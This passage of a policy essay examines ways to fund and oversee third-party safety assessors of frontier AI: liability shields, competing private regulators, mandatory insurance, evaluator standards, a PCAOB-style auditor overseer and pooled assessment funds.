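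The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. Injured people or their families could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Lawmakers may fear that no verifier would accept the work if a single mistake could bankrupt it. But the protection removes the kind of financial pressure that AIUC's founders rely on in their reply, so the main pressure on IVOs to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

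### Competing private regulators

These bills are based on *regulatory markets*, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed. In the essay's summary, governments decide what safety outcomes they want and license private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

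The case for such a market is that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that their rules go out of date quickly. Private regulators are closer to the technology. If they compete, one that finds a cheaper way to reach the same level of safety gains clients, and the others have to improve. A government only has to measure outcomes and remove the licence of any regulator that falls short. Each regulator would, by design, both write standards and check compliance, because what it learned from the checks would be its main advantage over competitors.

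The argument depends on the government being able to measure outcomes, which is realistic for common harms. If one regulator's clients leak customer data twice as often as another's, officials could find out within a year or two.

Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge private regulators by whether their clients cause one. Suppose a government will accept a 1% chance per developer of a catastrophe each year. A strict regulator keeps its four clients at 1%, and a lax one lets its four clients reach 5%. Over five years, each regulator supervises the equivalent of 20 years of one developer's work. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 82% under the strict regulator (0.99^20) and 36% under the lax one (0.95^20). A government that waited for outcomes would often keep the lax regulator and sometimes punish the strict one for bad luck, and it would learn only from the disasters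 it had hoped to prevent.

Connecticut's pilot suits the idea better than the FRONTIER Act does because it deals mainly with measurable harms such as injuries, property damage and privacy violations. But the state has left little time to measure them. The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins, and the department still has to approve the IVOs within that time.

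For catastrophic risk, officials would have to judge an IVO's methods in advance, as the FRONTIER Act allows. But telling a good test for biological risk from a bad one takes most of the expertise needed to write one, and private regulators were meant to be used because officials lacked that expertise.

Competition could also push standards down. If the department licensed three IVOs that differed in strictness, a developer could choose the most lenient. The sponsor in Lerner and Tirole's model needs a certifier that users believe, whereas the developer would need only one that the government still licensed, so the government's minimum requirements could become the standard that developers actually have to meet.

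### Making developers buy insurance

The essay's main objection to IVOs is that developers would typically choose and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers could lose their own money if they underestimated a developer's risk.

This proposal would change the assessor's incentives more than AIUC's scheme does. Every developer would have to be insured. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that misjudged the risk and charged too little for a dangerous model would lose its own money. The same insurer could still set the conditions for cover and check whether the developer met them, and it could tighten them after a near miss. It would have less reason than an ordinary certifier to hide a flaw in its conditions, because each further claim would cost it money.

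The limits are similar to those of AIUC's policies, but more serious for frontier models. An insurer that provides $1 billion of cover loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $200 billion one. It has good reason to make either less likely, but no financial reason to reduce the damage from $200 billion to $2 billion. Insurance also covers only harm for which somebody can hold the developer liable. Insurers usually spread their risks across many separate clients, but a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

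Governments could pay for losses above the limit. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, has talked about government as an insurer of last resort, according to TBPN Digest. The public would then bear the worst risks, and would need its own say in how safe a model had to be. Mandatory insurance therefore suits frequent, moderately expensive accidents better than the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act covers.

### Evaluators who set rules for themselves

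A forum of evaluators promotes AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations. It covers how testing is done, while AIUC-1 covers the systems being tested. Following AEF-1 does not give an evaluator the power to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

A common standard could help evaluators resist pressure from the developers they depend on. If one evaluator asks for better access or the freedom to publish its findings, a developer can choose another that asks for less. The developer loses this option if all credible evaluators insist on the same conditions. It can still refuse any outside evaluation, unless a law or an important customer requires one.

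The forum's members have an interest in the rules for their own profession, as American auditors did when they wrote theirs. Established evaluators could adopt conditions that a small newcomer cannot afford to meet. Writing a standard for evaluators also doesn't establish whether a particular evaluator followed it, so someone outside the forum would have to check.

### An overseer and a different way to pay

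*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that policymakers create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors. The government would give final approval to the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. As a non-profit outside government, it should be able to adapt about as fast as a private company.

The proposal's many authors include Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, and people from Fathom, METR and UL Solutions. Several authors work for organisations that such an overseer might supervise. Listed authors do not necessarily endorse every part of the proposal.

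An overseer of this kind could decide who was fit to audit for AIUC and examine how AIUC ran its tests. That would address the conflict of interest in AIUC accrediting its own auditors. AIUC could still write AIUC-1, test agents against it and issue the certificates. The overseer's standards would cover how to conduct an audit, but auditors would still have considerable freedom to define their own measurements and criteria. The overseer would also depend on the government that approved its standards, and such dependence has proved to be a weakness of the PCAOB.

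The proposal includes other safeguards against pressure from clients. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting a new job. Developers could still pay their own auditors, however, so the proposal also calls for urgent work on other payment models.

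Tech Policy Press published one such model, a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund. Frontier developers would pool money to pay for independent assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide some of the initial capital. An assessor who criticised one developer would no longer lose that developer's fee, because the money would come from the pool.

The developers would still share interests. If the fund paid for an assessment method that made all their models look dangerous, they could agree to reduce their contributions. The Forum is their own association, so if it controlled the fund, they would still have influence over who got the work. The Gujarat trial combined its central pool with random assignment and back-checks, which the fund would also need.

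A stronger version would combine the two ideas. The overseer would collect a compulsory levy from developers, assign an auditor to each and have a second team repeat some of the tests. A developer could not then choose a lenient auditor or stop paying a strict one. But the auditors would depend on the overseer for all their work, so an auditor that thought the overseer's standards were too weak would have much the same reason to keep quiet as an AIUC-1 auditor has today.
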